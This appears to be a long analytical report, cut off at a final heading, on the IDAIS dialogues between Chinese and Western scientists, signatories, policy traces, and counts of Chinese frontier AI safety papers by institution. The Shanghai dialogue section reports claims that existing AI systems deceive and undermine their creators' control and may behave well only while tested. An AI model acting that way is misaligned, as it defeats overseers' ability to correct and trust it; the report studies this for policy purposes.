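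The statement contains no figures for the thresholds or for "serious" losses. The signatories call on researchers to find ways to measure the red lines before there is a meaningful risk of crossing them. Under the market access proposal, China and the United States would have to accept an outside judgement of their domestic laws, which is a lot to ask of either. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes the Chinese officials as enthusiastic on the second day, but it doesn't name them or link their enthusiasm to any particular measure. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the model developer 01.AI, was one of the company heads present, but he isn't on the list of signatories.

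### Who signed for China

Thirteen of the 24 Beijing signatories worked in China or had made their careers there, as did 15 of the 32 in Shanghai. The table uses the posts given in IDAIS's lists. The organisers have updated some entries since the meetings. For example, the Beijing list includes Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize, which he won seven months after the meeting.

| Employer | Beijing, March 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
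|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None | Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (all also at Tsinghua) | Andrew Yao | Andrew Yao, Xu Wei, He Tianxing |
| Tsinghua University | Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan | Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan |
| Other universities and academies | Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Yang Yaodong (Peking University) | Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong (both Fudan University) |
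| CAICT | None | Wei Kai, Hu Naying |
| Companies | Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital, AsiaInfo) | Zhu Yibo (Stepfun), Tian Tian (RealAI) |
| Other | Fu Ying (former diplomat) | Fu Ying, Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |

BAAI's commitment in Beijing was unusually visible, since its chairman, founding chairman and director all signed the statement. Shanghai AI Laboratory was more reserved at its own meeting. Its director, Zhou Bowen, attended but did not sign, though two of his research scientists did. Zhou may have joined for only part of the programme, but his signature would have been better evidence of the laboratory's position.

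The Venice meeting of September 2024 dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Light testing would be enough for models below the thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Zhang Hongjiang and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI signed the statement, as did two scientists from the Shanghai laboratory.

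### Deception and misalignment in Shanghai

The fourth dialogue ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the city's World AI Conference. The Safe AI Forum's Chinese partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory. BAAI did not host the dialogue, and nobody from the academy signed the resulting statement. The move to another city could explain this, as could BAAI's addition to the US Entity List four months earlier.

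The meeting focused on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers want, and particularly on the danger that such a system would deceive them. The signatories concluded that some existing systems show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The tendency is the stronger finding, because a system that can deceive its developers might never do so. The signatories thought there was growing evidence of models that did, and they included examples and case studies in the statement.

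The signatories wanted developers to assure safety through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They called on governments to agree on verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards to a finished model.

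Much of the Shanghai statement repeats earlier ones, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement. The one important difference Concordia AI finds is that earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future. Deception, last on the Beijing list, also became the main topic. The Shanghai signatories wanted red lines for behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system must never take, whereas much of the Beijing list concerns what a system is capable of. Developers will probably find a limit on behaviour easier to accept, because a powerful model with good safeguards can stay within it. But such a limit is harder to check in advance, because a deceptive model may behave well during a test.

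Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who come from a different part of the Chinese state, also signed the Shanghai text. Wei directs the AI institute at CAICT, where Hu also works, and both hold posts in CAICT's industry alliance. They are closer to the people who write rules and test products for Chinese companies than anyone from BAAI was.

After their technical discussions, the participants met senior officials and technology executives, as they had in Beijing. On 24 July Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the party's 24-member top leadership. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes this meeting as part of the preparations for the conference. According to Concordia AI, Yao and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also attended. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with the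 officials he met that week, but the officials' published summaries mention safety only in general terms.

### The London meeting of April 2026

A fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute organised it, so it had no Chinese host. Its full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

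This statement is about people who misuse AI. The participants expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. The statement mentions loss of control only as a later danger, for which the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning, and does not use the phrase "red line".

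The proposals are more practical than those from Beijing. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and would write them into a legal agreement, because the participants did not think voluntary promises were enough. Countries with leading AI industries, above all the United States and China, would build their own capacity to test models for both dangers. The participants considered delays especially important for open-weight models. They also recommended that developers of these models filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, though they regarded this as a way to gain time. Both measures would affect China's open-weight developers.

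### Traces in Chinese policy and company documents

Ya-Qin Zhang has made the strongest claim for the series' influence. After the Venice meeting, he said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a FAR.AI announcement. Zhang is well connected and may know of cases that aren't public, but he is one of the four conveners and did not name a policy.

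Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework of July 2025 is the closest match in wording. It sets red lines and early-warning levels for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. A direct link is plausible, since scientists from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. However, Zhou Bowen had proposed warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, so the laboratory cannot have taken its two-level scheme from the Venice text. It could have taken the term "red line" from the Beijing statement, or both could have drawn on ideas that safety researchers were already discussing.

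Company commitments are a better test, because the red lines were meant to bind developers. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue closed, CAICT released an updated set of voluntary commitments with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state think tank, according to Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Twenty-two companies had signed. Their promises include preventing safety risks "in frontier fields", but Concordia AI found that the document does not define those risks. It was probably too late to add anything from that week's dialogue. But the Beijing red lines had been public for 16 months, and people in CAICT's own AI institute were sympathetic enough to sign the Shanghai statement. Either nobody proposed the five lines to the companies or the proposal failed.

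The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference published the same weekend, has more in common with the Venice statement. It includes emergency response, sharing information about threats, and mutual recognition of safety tests between countries. These are also ordinary tools of international regulation, so officials could have arrived at them without IDAIS.

President Xi Jinping went further in July 2026, when he told the conference that countries must keep refining measures to prevent loss of control and called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes these remarks. MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to restrain AI development, compiled the memo to show China's willingness to coordinate. In the fuller Chinese text published by People's Daily (2026), the first of Xi's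 four points is about open cooperation and innovation, and he encourages open-source development. "Early warning" and "emergency response" are also stock phrases in Chinese disaster policy, so they are weak evidence that his speechwriters had read the Venice statement.

Concern about loss of control also reached the leadership by other routes. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's conference that systems in charge of their own training could go beyond what people can predict or control. His warning closely resembles the first Beijing red line, but he had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. Chinese officials may also have had diplomatic reasons to take up the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions,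 and that its immediate priority was economic growth through AI innovation.

Foreign uses of the statements are easier to document but do not prove much more. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements, but this shows only that someone read them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American and Chinese negotiators discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, but IDAIS is not the only unofficial channel between the two countries. R. David Edelman's *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) draws on his seven years in a separate dialogue on AI and national security, and people in either dialogue could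 have suggested the idea.

All of this shows only shared vocabulary. Showing that the dialogues changed Chinese policy would require more specific evidence, such as a policy draft that cites one of their statements, or an official's account of how a statement affected a decision.

### What unofficial diplomacy can achieve

Supporters of the dialogues often have the Pugwash conferences in mind. These meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War began in 1957 with about thirty participants, and Gardels credits them with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later agreements. He isn't a neutral judge, since he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice dialogue, but the comparison is useful. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and IDAIS is only three years old. The comparison is limited, though, because governments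 built nuclear weapons and could agree to limit them, while companies build most advanced AI. An agreement between scientists and officials does not bind those companies unless a government turns it into law.

A more modest argument for the dialogues is that they give researchers in different countries common terms. If China and the United States are ever to accept each other's safety tests, their testers will need to mean the same thing by "self-replication". The Beijing text at least specifies that the term includes building an equally capable successor. Some signatories also work on more technical agreements. Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who signed in Shanghai, contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out priorities for safety research. So did Xiao Yajun of Huawei, which is not represented among the signatories of the first four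 dialogues. Technical agreements seem to reach company researchers who haven't signed any warning about catastrophe.

Common terms can settle only some questions. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that scientists can determine which capabilities to test, what evidence to require and how to check a model without exposing its weights, but that where to put a red line remains a political choice. The five Beijing lines support this view. Scientists could design a test for autonomous cyberattacks, but they can't determine scientifically how much financial loss is "serious".

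The main objection is that the signatories speak only for themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, a comparable warning about AI and biology that Yao, Zeng Yi and Tse signed, states that the affiliations do not imply endorsement by any institution. The IDAIS lists can sensibly be read the same way. The organisers also choose whom to invite, and many of the guests, including Huang Tiejun, were worried about extreme risks long beforehand. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general believe.

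Few of the Chinese signatories could order a change in how a company trains or releases its models. The clearest exception is Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading model developer, who signed in Beijing. Li Hang headed research at ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo, who signed in Shanghai, co-founded the developer Stepfun. RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian, signed both times, but the company is better known for AI security than for large models. None of the first four lists includes anyone from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

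## Counts of safety papers by institution

Published papers are a broader record than signatures because they show who does the research. Concordia AI does most of the counting. Its database covers Chinese papers on frontier AI safety since April 2023 and shows fast growth, mostly at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the only state-backed institute with a large recorded share of the papers.

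### Growth since 2023

| Period | Papers per month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 (approximately) | 6 | Seven-month average |
| Half-year before May 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The two averages come from Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*. The two later figures come from the July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, puts output at 50 to 60 papers a month, but that number also comes from Concordia AI's database, so it is not an independent count.

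The podcast describes the growth as more than tenfold, from a couple of papers a month in 2023. The rise to April 2026 is slightly under tenfold from the 2024 report's average of six, and slightly under fourfold from early 2024. The later figures are also for single months, and researchers tend to release papers in bursts around conference deadlines, so part of the difference between a June figure and an April one could be seasonal. Research on large models of every kind has grown since 2023, so the increase doesn't show that safety's share of Chinese AI research has risen.

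Even so, the growth is probably real, since seasonal bursts are very unlikely to explain a rise from 15 papers to 57. How China compares with other countries is much less certain. The podcast's host estimated that the United States or the English-speaking world produces between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, but got those numbers by asking chatbots.

### How Concordia AI selects and credits papers

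For the 2024 report, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, including only work on large models or on AI models for scientific research. This restriction made the dataset more reliable but excluded many relevant papers about smaller models. Interpretability was affected most, because much of that research uses small models.

"Frontier" in this count describes the model a paper studies, so the paper itself need not be about severe harm. Some papers in the 2024 report test whether models seek power or help people misuse chemistry. Others cover watermarking AI-written text, detecting faked images, or whether a model's values carry over from one language to another. The number of papers on frontier risk itself is presumably well below 57 a month.

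Concordia AI used a separate rule to identify key research groups. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on three or more papers. Those authors are usually the senior people guiding the work. A middle author from a state laboratory would not help that laboratory qualify, even if they did much of the work.

Eleven groups passed Concordia AI's test in May 2024, down from 13 the previous October, because Concordia had made the test much stricter. It dropped five groups, added four, and counted two Tsinghua University groups as one because Professor Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both. Seven of the groups were at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. Microsoft's Beijing research arm and ByteDance had one each, though ByteDance's safety researchers were in the United States. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed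 institute, also passed. BAAI was not among these ten groups.

By July 2026 the list had grown to 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. Universities therefore had 71 per cent of the groups, but their share of the papers may differ, because under the 2024 rule a group with three papers counts the same as a group with thirty. The other eight groups probably include companies as well as state-backed institutes, so only a few are likely to be state-backed.

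Funding helps explain why universities dominate. In the United States, much of the field began in small non-profits with wealthy patrons, and The Cognitive Revolution found almost no equivalent in China. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money". Foreign charities can't easily fund them, because Chinese law requires the charities either to register an office or to send the money through a Chinese partner's bank account. A researcher who wants to work on safety full-time therefore needs a post at an established institution, and most such posts are at universities.

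The universities are still adding capacity. Tsinghua's College of AI launched a safety hub in July 2026 that will host foreign researchers and send its own students abroad. Speakers at the launch said the hub's funding came from neither the government nor the university, so private donors may be starting to take an interest. Any papers from the hub will count toward the universities' total.

### What one paper in ten means

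EconoTimes reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in the 2026 edition. The edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. If monthly output stayed between 36 and 57 papers, the year's total would be about 430 to 680, and the laboratory would have co-authored about 40 to 70 of them.

The laboratory's share of this work depends on how one counts joint papers. If a doctoral student at a university is the first author and a scientist at the laboratory is a co-author, the laboratory could receive full credit, half credit or none. The table applies each rule to six of one month's 57 papers under two hypothetical splits. In the first, the laboratory led two of the six and universities led four. In the second, universities led all six.

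| Credit for a university-led paper | Laboratory led two of six | Laboratory led none |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 papers (11%) | 6 papers (11%) |
| Half | 4 papers (7%) | 3 papers (5%) |
| None | 2 papers (4%) | 0 papers (0%) |

"Co-authored" suggests full credit, the most generous counting rule. This is a reasonable way to measure how many projects the laboratory takes part in, but it also gives full credit to every other institution on a paper, so the institutions' shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The laboratory's share is a tenth, but the other institutions' share is not simply the remaining nine-tenths, because universities co-authored some of the laboratory's papers.

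Dividing credit by the number of authors would be fairer in some ways. If two of a paper's eight authors worked at the laboratory, the laboratory would get credit for a quarter of the paper. However, this method counts every author's work equally and gives no credit for paying for the computing, which might be the laboratory's largest contribution.

### Joint appointments

These rules all assume that each author belongs to one institution, but many senior Chinese researchers belong to two. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, also has a university faculty page. He is the last author of *R²AI*, a 2025 safety paper that The Cognitive Revolution attributes to the laboratory, but someone who started from his faculty page could credit him to the university instead. The Qi Zhi scientists at the dialogues and many of BAAI's scholars also hold university posts.

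A professor may split the week between a university and a state laboratory. If the professor supervises a student's paper and lists both employers, a count by affiliation credits both, while a count by first author credits the student's university. Concordia AI's rule for key groups depends on the professor, so someone has to decide which group the professor leads. Huang Minlie's case was easy because both of his groups were at Tsinghua. If one had been at a state laboratory, merging them would have moved papers between the laboratory and university counts.

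Joint appointments can make a laboratory's count too high or too low. The laboratory may get credit for work that a professor would have done anyway, or miss it when a scholar uses its money but lists only a university. Small differences between institutions therefore mean little, but a difference between six papers a month and one would be much harder to explain by joint appointments.

### Whether the Shanghai laboratory is the largest state producer

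Among institutes separate from the universities and ministries, it very probably is. In 2024 it was the only such institute among the ten groups named above, and by 2026 it contributed to about a tenth of China's safety papers. IAPS describes the institute's main purpose as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs, which makes its safety output more impressive.

EconoTimes gives no share for BAAI, Peng Cheng Laboratory or Zhejiang Lab, which weakens the case that the Shanghai laboratory leads them. To overtake it, BAAI would need its name on more than six papers in a month like April 2026. Even allowing for work that BAAI's scholars publish under their universities' names, that seems unlikely given Logogram's judgement that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab publish little on safety.

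A broader definition of "state" changes the ranking. The Institute of Automation belongs to the central government through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. However, *AI Safety in China #19*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter that lists CnAISDA's founding members, places it under "Top Universities and Research Institutes" rather than "State-backed Labs". The distinction helps describe how institutions work, but by ownership the institute is at least as much a state body as a city-funded laboratory.

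The education ministry runs Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, so these universities are also state institutions. If they are included, the laboratory's first place is doubtful. In 2024 Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong each had two key groups, and comparing a whole laboratory with one professor's group is misleading. Tsinghua as a whole may well publish more safety papers than the laboratory does. Settling this would require totals for whole universities, counted by the same rule as the laboratory's.

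A database of papers and preprints could easily miss most of the safety work by CAICT, a ministry think tank, because much of it consists of tests and reports rather than academic papers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies can register for the latest round of testing and translates part of a CAICT research report published in November 2025.

The narrow ranking shows that the Shanghai laboratory has people and methods for frontier safety research, but about nine in ten papers have no author from the laboratory. It could still coordinate other researchers without co-writing their papers, for example by setting their priorities or controlling their grants, but the counts provide no evidence of that. They are consistent with a field in which professors mostly run their own projects and one large laboratory often joins in.

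### Quality and influence

These counts weight every paper equally, whether it changes how developers test models or nobody reads it. In 2024, Concordia AI tried to judge quality by the records of the groups' leaders. Eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a major conference's best-paper award, or who was in the top 2 per cent of their field by a citation-based ranking. *The State of AI Safety in China* infers that the groups' future safety work is likely to be good.

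This is fairly weak evidence of talent. The citation data ended in 2022, before most of these groups had published anything on the safety of large models, and the awards could be for work in any part of machine learning. The report describes the measures as incomplete and lagging. A better test would be to have specialists read a random sample of each institution's papers without knowing where they came from.

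Influence is even harder to measure by counting papers. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen became chair of an AI safety group within the standards committee TC260 in 2026. A sentence he gets into a standard could affect more companies than dozens of papers, but it would not add to his laboratory's publication count. A company might also read all of the laboratory's papers without changing its practices.

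### Reliance on Concordia AI

Almost every number here comes from one organisation, Concordia AI, which decides what counts as a frontier safety paper, which Chinese contributions are substantial and which groups are important. It also has an interest in making the field appear to be growing, because growth makes its advice to developers, its risk monitor and its briefings for foreigners easier to justify. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026. A mistake in its database could therefore reach both the developers it advises and the foreigners it briefs.

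Concordia AI has even closer ties to the Shanghai laboratory, a partner that it ranks highly. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the two organisations published the laboratory's risk framework together in July 2025. A year later, Zhou Bowen was a featured speaker at Concordia AI's safety forum during the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, wrote the 2026 edition with three co-authors.

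There is no sign that Concordia AI inflated the figures, and some of its conduct suggests it did not. In 2024 it used a stricter test that shortened its list of key groups, though a looser one would have produced a more striking result. It also publishes unwelcome results, such as its risk monitor's May 2026 finding that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

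The partnership is more likely to have a subtle effect on the count by influencing which papers Concordia AI notices. Its staff presumably hear about the Shanghai laboratory's papers early and know the researchers there, so they may be less likely to overlook the laboratory's work than that of a smaller institute in another city. Outsiders can check for this because Concordia AI publishes its list of papers online. They could search separately for papers by BAAI, the Institute of Automation and the big universities, see how many the database missed, and then recount every institution's share under the same rule.

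## Why Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab publish little on frontier safety

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou are of similar standing to BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, but they rarely appear in accounts of Chinese safety research. This is probably because their founders wanted computing systems and networks, and the laboratories hired people to build them. Peng Cheng has described its mission publicly, but it is an inference that this mission explains a low safety output, and the output may not be as low as it appears.

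### How firm the evidence is

Most of the evidence is indirect. Neither laboratory was among the ten research groups named from Concordia AI's 2024 list, and no signatory of the Beijing or Shanghai dialogue statements was listed under either one. *AI Safety in China #19* lists three state-backed laboratories among CnAISDA's founding members: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Whoever chose the members evidently did not regard Shenzhen or Hangzhou, where Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab are based, as main centres of safety work.

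Lists like these reflect reputation and connections as well as research. A more direct test would be to collect every paper from 2025 and 2026 whose authors list either laboratory as an affiliation and sort the papers by subject. This is laborious because searching preprints by topic does not reliably identify authors' affiliations. Without such a count, one can say only that outside observers have noticed little frontier safety work from either laboratory.

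Peng Cheng has some published work on frontier safety. Its director, Gao Wen, is the last author of the 2021 paper on runaway AI, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues). Some of the paper's proposals would suit a computing laboratory, such as explicit rules that limit what an AI system may do, and a monitor that checks the system's behaviour over time and interrupts it when something looks wrong. However, a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on secure and self-reliant AI funded the paper. Gao belongs to that academy, so the paper may owe more to his role there than to any programme at Peng Cheng.

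Peng Cheng has also had help with alignment, which means training a model to act as people intend. Yang Yaodong, the Peking University professor who co-wrote the 2025 paper on deceptive models, took a leading role in aligning the laboratory's 33-billion-parameter language model and is BAAI's chief scientist for language model safety, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Yaodong Yang*. Aligning a released model usually means teaching it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This is somewhat relevant to misuse, but it does not test for dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

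Both laboratories also do "security" work that is distinct from frontier safety. *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (Gao, 2020), a slide deck for the UN's AI for Good programme, uses the word for protecting the data that people share to train models. Xinhua reported that in 2020 Zhejiang Lab listed security among the aims of its computing projects, alongside computing power and energy efficiency, so there the word most likely means the security of computer systems.

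Peng Cheng's cyber range, a simulated network in which people practise attack and defence, would be a good place to test whether an AI agent can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. Such a test would count as frontier safety research, but MERICS describes the range as a place for cybersecurity training and development and does not mention tests of that kind.

### Computing networks, chips and science

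Peng Cheng Laboratory lists its main research areas as network communication, cyberspace and "network intelligence" in its recruitment text on China University Jobs. Its main mission is to serve national strategy on broadband and new networks and to support the development of Shenzhen and the surrounding region.

The clearest example is China Computing Net, which the laboratory leads with Huawei. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes it as a grid linking AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers. Gao compares it to the electricity supply, because users would pay for computing without caring where the machines are. The grid can also combine different kinds of chips, which is useful when American export controls keep the best ones out of China.

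The grid is part of a national programme that China's central planning agency launched in 2021 and that the authorities wanted running by 2025. In July 2026 Gao told the World AI Conference that the first of three stages was 70 per cent complete, according to Webull, an investment platform. By then, a single real-time database covered 70 per cent of the country's computing resources, and the National Data Administration had access to it.

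This database could be more useful for managing frontier risk than many papers. The scientists at the 2024 Beijing dialogue wanted governments to register large training runs. That would require knowing where the large computers are and how heavily they are used, and Peng Cheng has already collected much of this information. Governments would also need to know who was training which model, which is much more sensitive information to ask companies for. Gao presented the database as a step towards sharing computing power, so its use for oversight is only a possibility.

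The laboratory has plenty of computing power. In November 2023 Gao announced that Cloud Brain III would use Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and reach up to 16,000 petaflops, or 16 million trillion operations a second, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). Real training runs use perhaps 40 per cent of a machine's top speed. At that rate, Cloud Brain III would take about two to three weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Safety tests typically need far less computing power, so a lack of it is a poor explanation for how few safety papers the laboratory publishes, although other users may have prior claims on the machine's time.

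Partners use much of this capacity. Peng Cheng's machines helped Huawei develop its PanGu language models, and the laboratory and Baidu introduced a way to train models jointly in the cloud. More recently, developers have used Cloud Brain to run DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. The laboratory also built its own language model, PengCheng Mind, with Huawei's MindSpore software and released it openly. Some of the work is less commercial. Peng Cheng Laboratory (2023) announced agreements with a national remote-sensing centre and Guangzhou University to use its Nebula system for astronomy, geography and mathematics, including data processing for the Square Kilometre Array, an international radio telescope.

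Zhejiang Lab's programme is harder to describe. The projects it launched in October 2020 were about "intelligent computing", which covers both designing computers for AI and using AI to run computers better. The laboratory also applies AI to science, for example in GeoGPT, a language model for earth scientists. Yujun Wei's researcher profile on the publisher Frontiers' network lists a post at the laboratory's Intelligent Social Governance Research Center, so the laboratory has had some interest in AI's effects on society too. The centre's name suggests work on social science and policy, and doesn't indicate that its staff test models.

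### Mission and local industry

If the laboratories' missions explain the gap, their largest projects should follow those missions closely, and an institute with a broader mission should have more room for safety. Peng Cheng fits this explanation well, since its computing grid, clusters and work on Chinese chips are what one would expect from its recruitment text. Its website describes the laboratory as part of a "whole-of-nation" system, in which the state brings companies and laboratories together to solve problems the leadership has chosen, including dependence on foreign chips. MERICS notes that a vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, had visited the laboratory by early 2024, and takes this as a sign of its growing importance. When work on computing attracts this kind of attention, a director has little reason to move staff to research on loss of control.

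Shanghai AI Laboratory works on AI in general, so a scientist there can propose a safety benchmark without leaving the institute's field. MERICS's *Profile* of the Shanghai laboratory mentions benchmarks for agreement with human values, resistance to attacks, and risks that range from toxic text to help with weapons of mass destruction. However, according to IAPS, its main purposes too were supporting industry and making technical breakthroughs. Its broad mission allowed the safety work but did not require it, so mission explains why Peng Cheng does little better than it explains why Shanghai does so much.

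The explanation is also plausible for Zhejiang Lab, but there is less evidence for it. The 2020 projects are consistent with it, but they are six years old, and the laboratory has changed directors since then.

Pressure to serve local companies is a related explanation, but it can't explain much of the difference between the four institutes because they all face it. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, appears in most of Peng Cheng's large AI projects, and Zhejiang Lab has ties to Alibaba. Companies also backed BAAI, and the Shanghai laboratory exists largely to support industry. Helping industry also doesn't rule out safety research, because a company that sells a model has commercial reasons to want it to refuse dangerous requests.

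### Leaders and models

Leadership seems an obvious explanation, since Logogram counts the heads of BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory among the Chinese scientists most vocal on safety. If leaders made the difference, a laboratory's safety research should reflect its director's concerns and increase when a director concerned about safety arrives.

Leaders' personal interest in safety does not explain the record well. Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper on runaway AI, yet Peng Cheng did not become known for such work. Huang Tiejun's long-standing concern did not make BAAI a major producer of safety research either. MERICS dates Zhou Bowen's appointment at the Shanghai laboratory to July 2024, the same month he called for more of the world's AI investment to go to safety. Concordia AI had already listed the laboratory among China's key safety groups in May, so he may well have expanded its safety work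 but did not start it.

The leaders' research backgrounds are no better a guide to how much a laboratory publishes on frontier safety. Gao's interests include smart cities that need less computing power, and Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab came from cloud computing, but the Shanghai laboratory's two directors didn't come from AI safety either. Zhou, for example, had run AI research at the online retailer JD.com. A leader's views probably affect speeches and invitations more than which papers the staff write, particularly where scientists choose many of their own problems.

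Training a leading general-purpose model might matter more, because a developer has to decide how its model should respond to dangerous requests and its staff can study the model during training. If this were the cause, safety work should appear around model releases and be rare elsewhere. Peng Cheng's one well-documented piece of alignment work did accompany a model. AI Frontiers reports that the Shanghai laboratory, which develops advanced models, published the results of frontier-risk tests and a strategy for reducing the risks in 2025. Zhejiang Lab is better known for specialised models such as GeoGPT, which give its staff fewer occasions to ask whether a general system could deceive its makers.

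But a laboratory can do safety research without training a leading model. University researchers, for example, can study the open-weight models that Chinese companies release. Releasing models isn't enough to produce safety research either, as BAAI's example shows. A developer that trains a model probably has to do some safety work, but it can borrow a specialist for that, as Peng Cheng did with Yang. A lasting research programme needs people whose main job is safety, and Peng Cheng's mission better explains why it would not have hired them.

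### The possibility of unpublished work

Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab might also do safety research and keep it private. Peng Cheng's researchers co-wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022, so if the laboratory had a large open programme on loss of control, some of that work would probably have appeared in the same international journals and conferences. But a careful institute would hold back its most sensitive results, such as how well a model can attack a power grid. Peng Cheng's security ties make such private work more plausible there than at most institutes.

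Unpublished safety work would still tend to leave traces, such as job advertisements for people who can test dangerous capabilities, safety chapters in model reports, or staff on government panels about extreme risks. Peng Cheng's recruitment text mentions none of these, but it is a short description of the whole laboratory and might omit a team of ten. Peng Cheng also takes part in technical standards work and, according to MERICS, has an important voice in Chinese AI governance on subjects such as brain-computer interfaces. Its staff could contribute to a safety standard through those channels without writing a paper.

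Open work is also easy to miss. Joint appointments can hide it here too, since Gao's 2020 slides list both Peng Cheng and Peking University under his name. The 2021 paper appeared in a Chinese engineering journal, so a search of only English-language preprints would miss it.

How much an empty search result reveals depends on how thorough the search was. In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a laboratory does or does not have a serious safety programme. A quick search would find nothing 95 per cent of the time if there is no programme, and 40 per cent of the time if there is one, because the papers carry a university's name or are in Chinese. An empty result should then raise the observer's confidence that there is no programme from 50 to about 70 per cent. An empty result from a full check of affiliations that missed only one real programme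 in ten would raise it to about 90 per cent. Even the full check would be almost useless for detecting a secret programme, because it would find nothing whether or not one existed.

Secret research could still serve the state. A ministry might use the results to decide which models to restrict. Companies, however, could follow the findings only if a regulator passed them on or turned them into a rule. They would then be obeying the regulator, and might not know that Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab had done the research.

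## Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° principle and safety training methods

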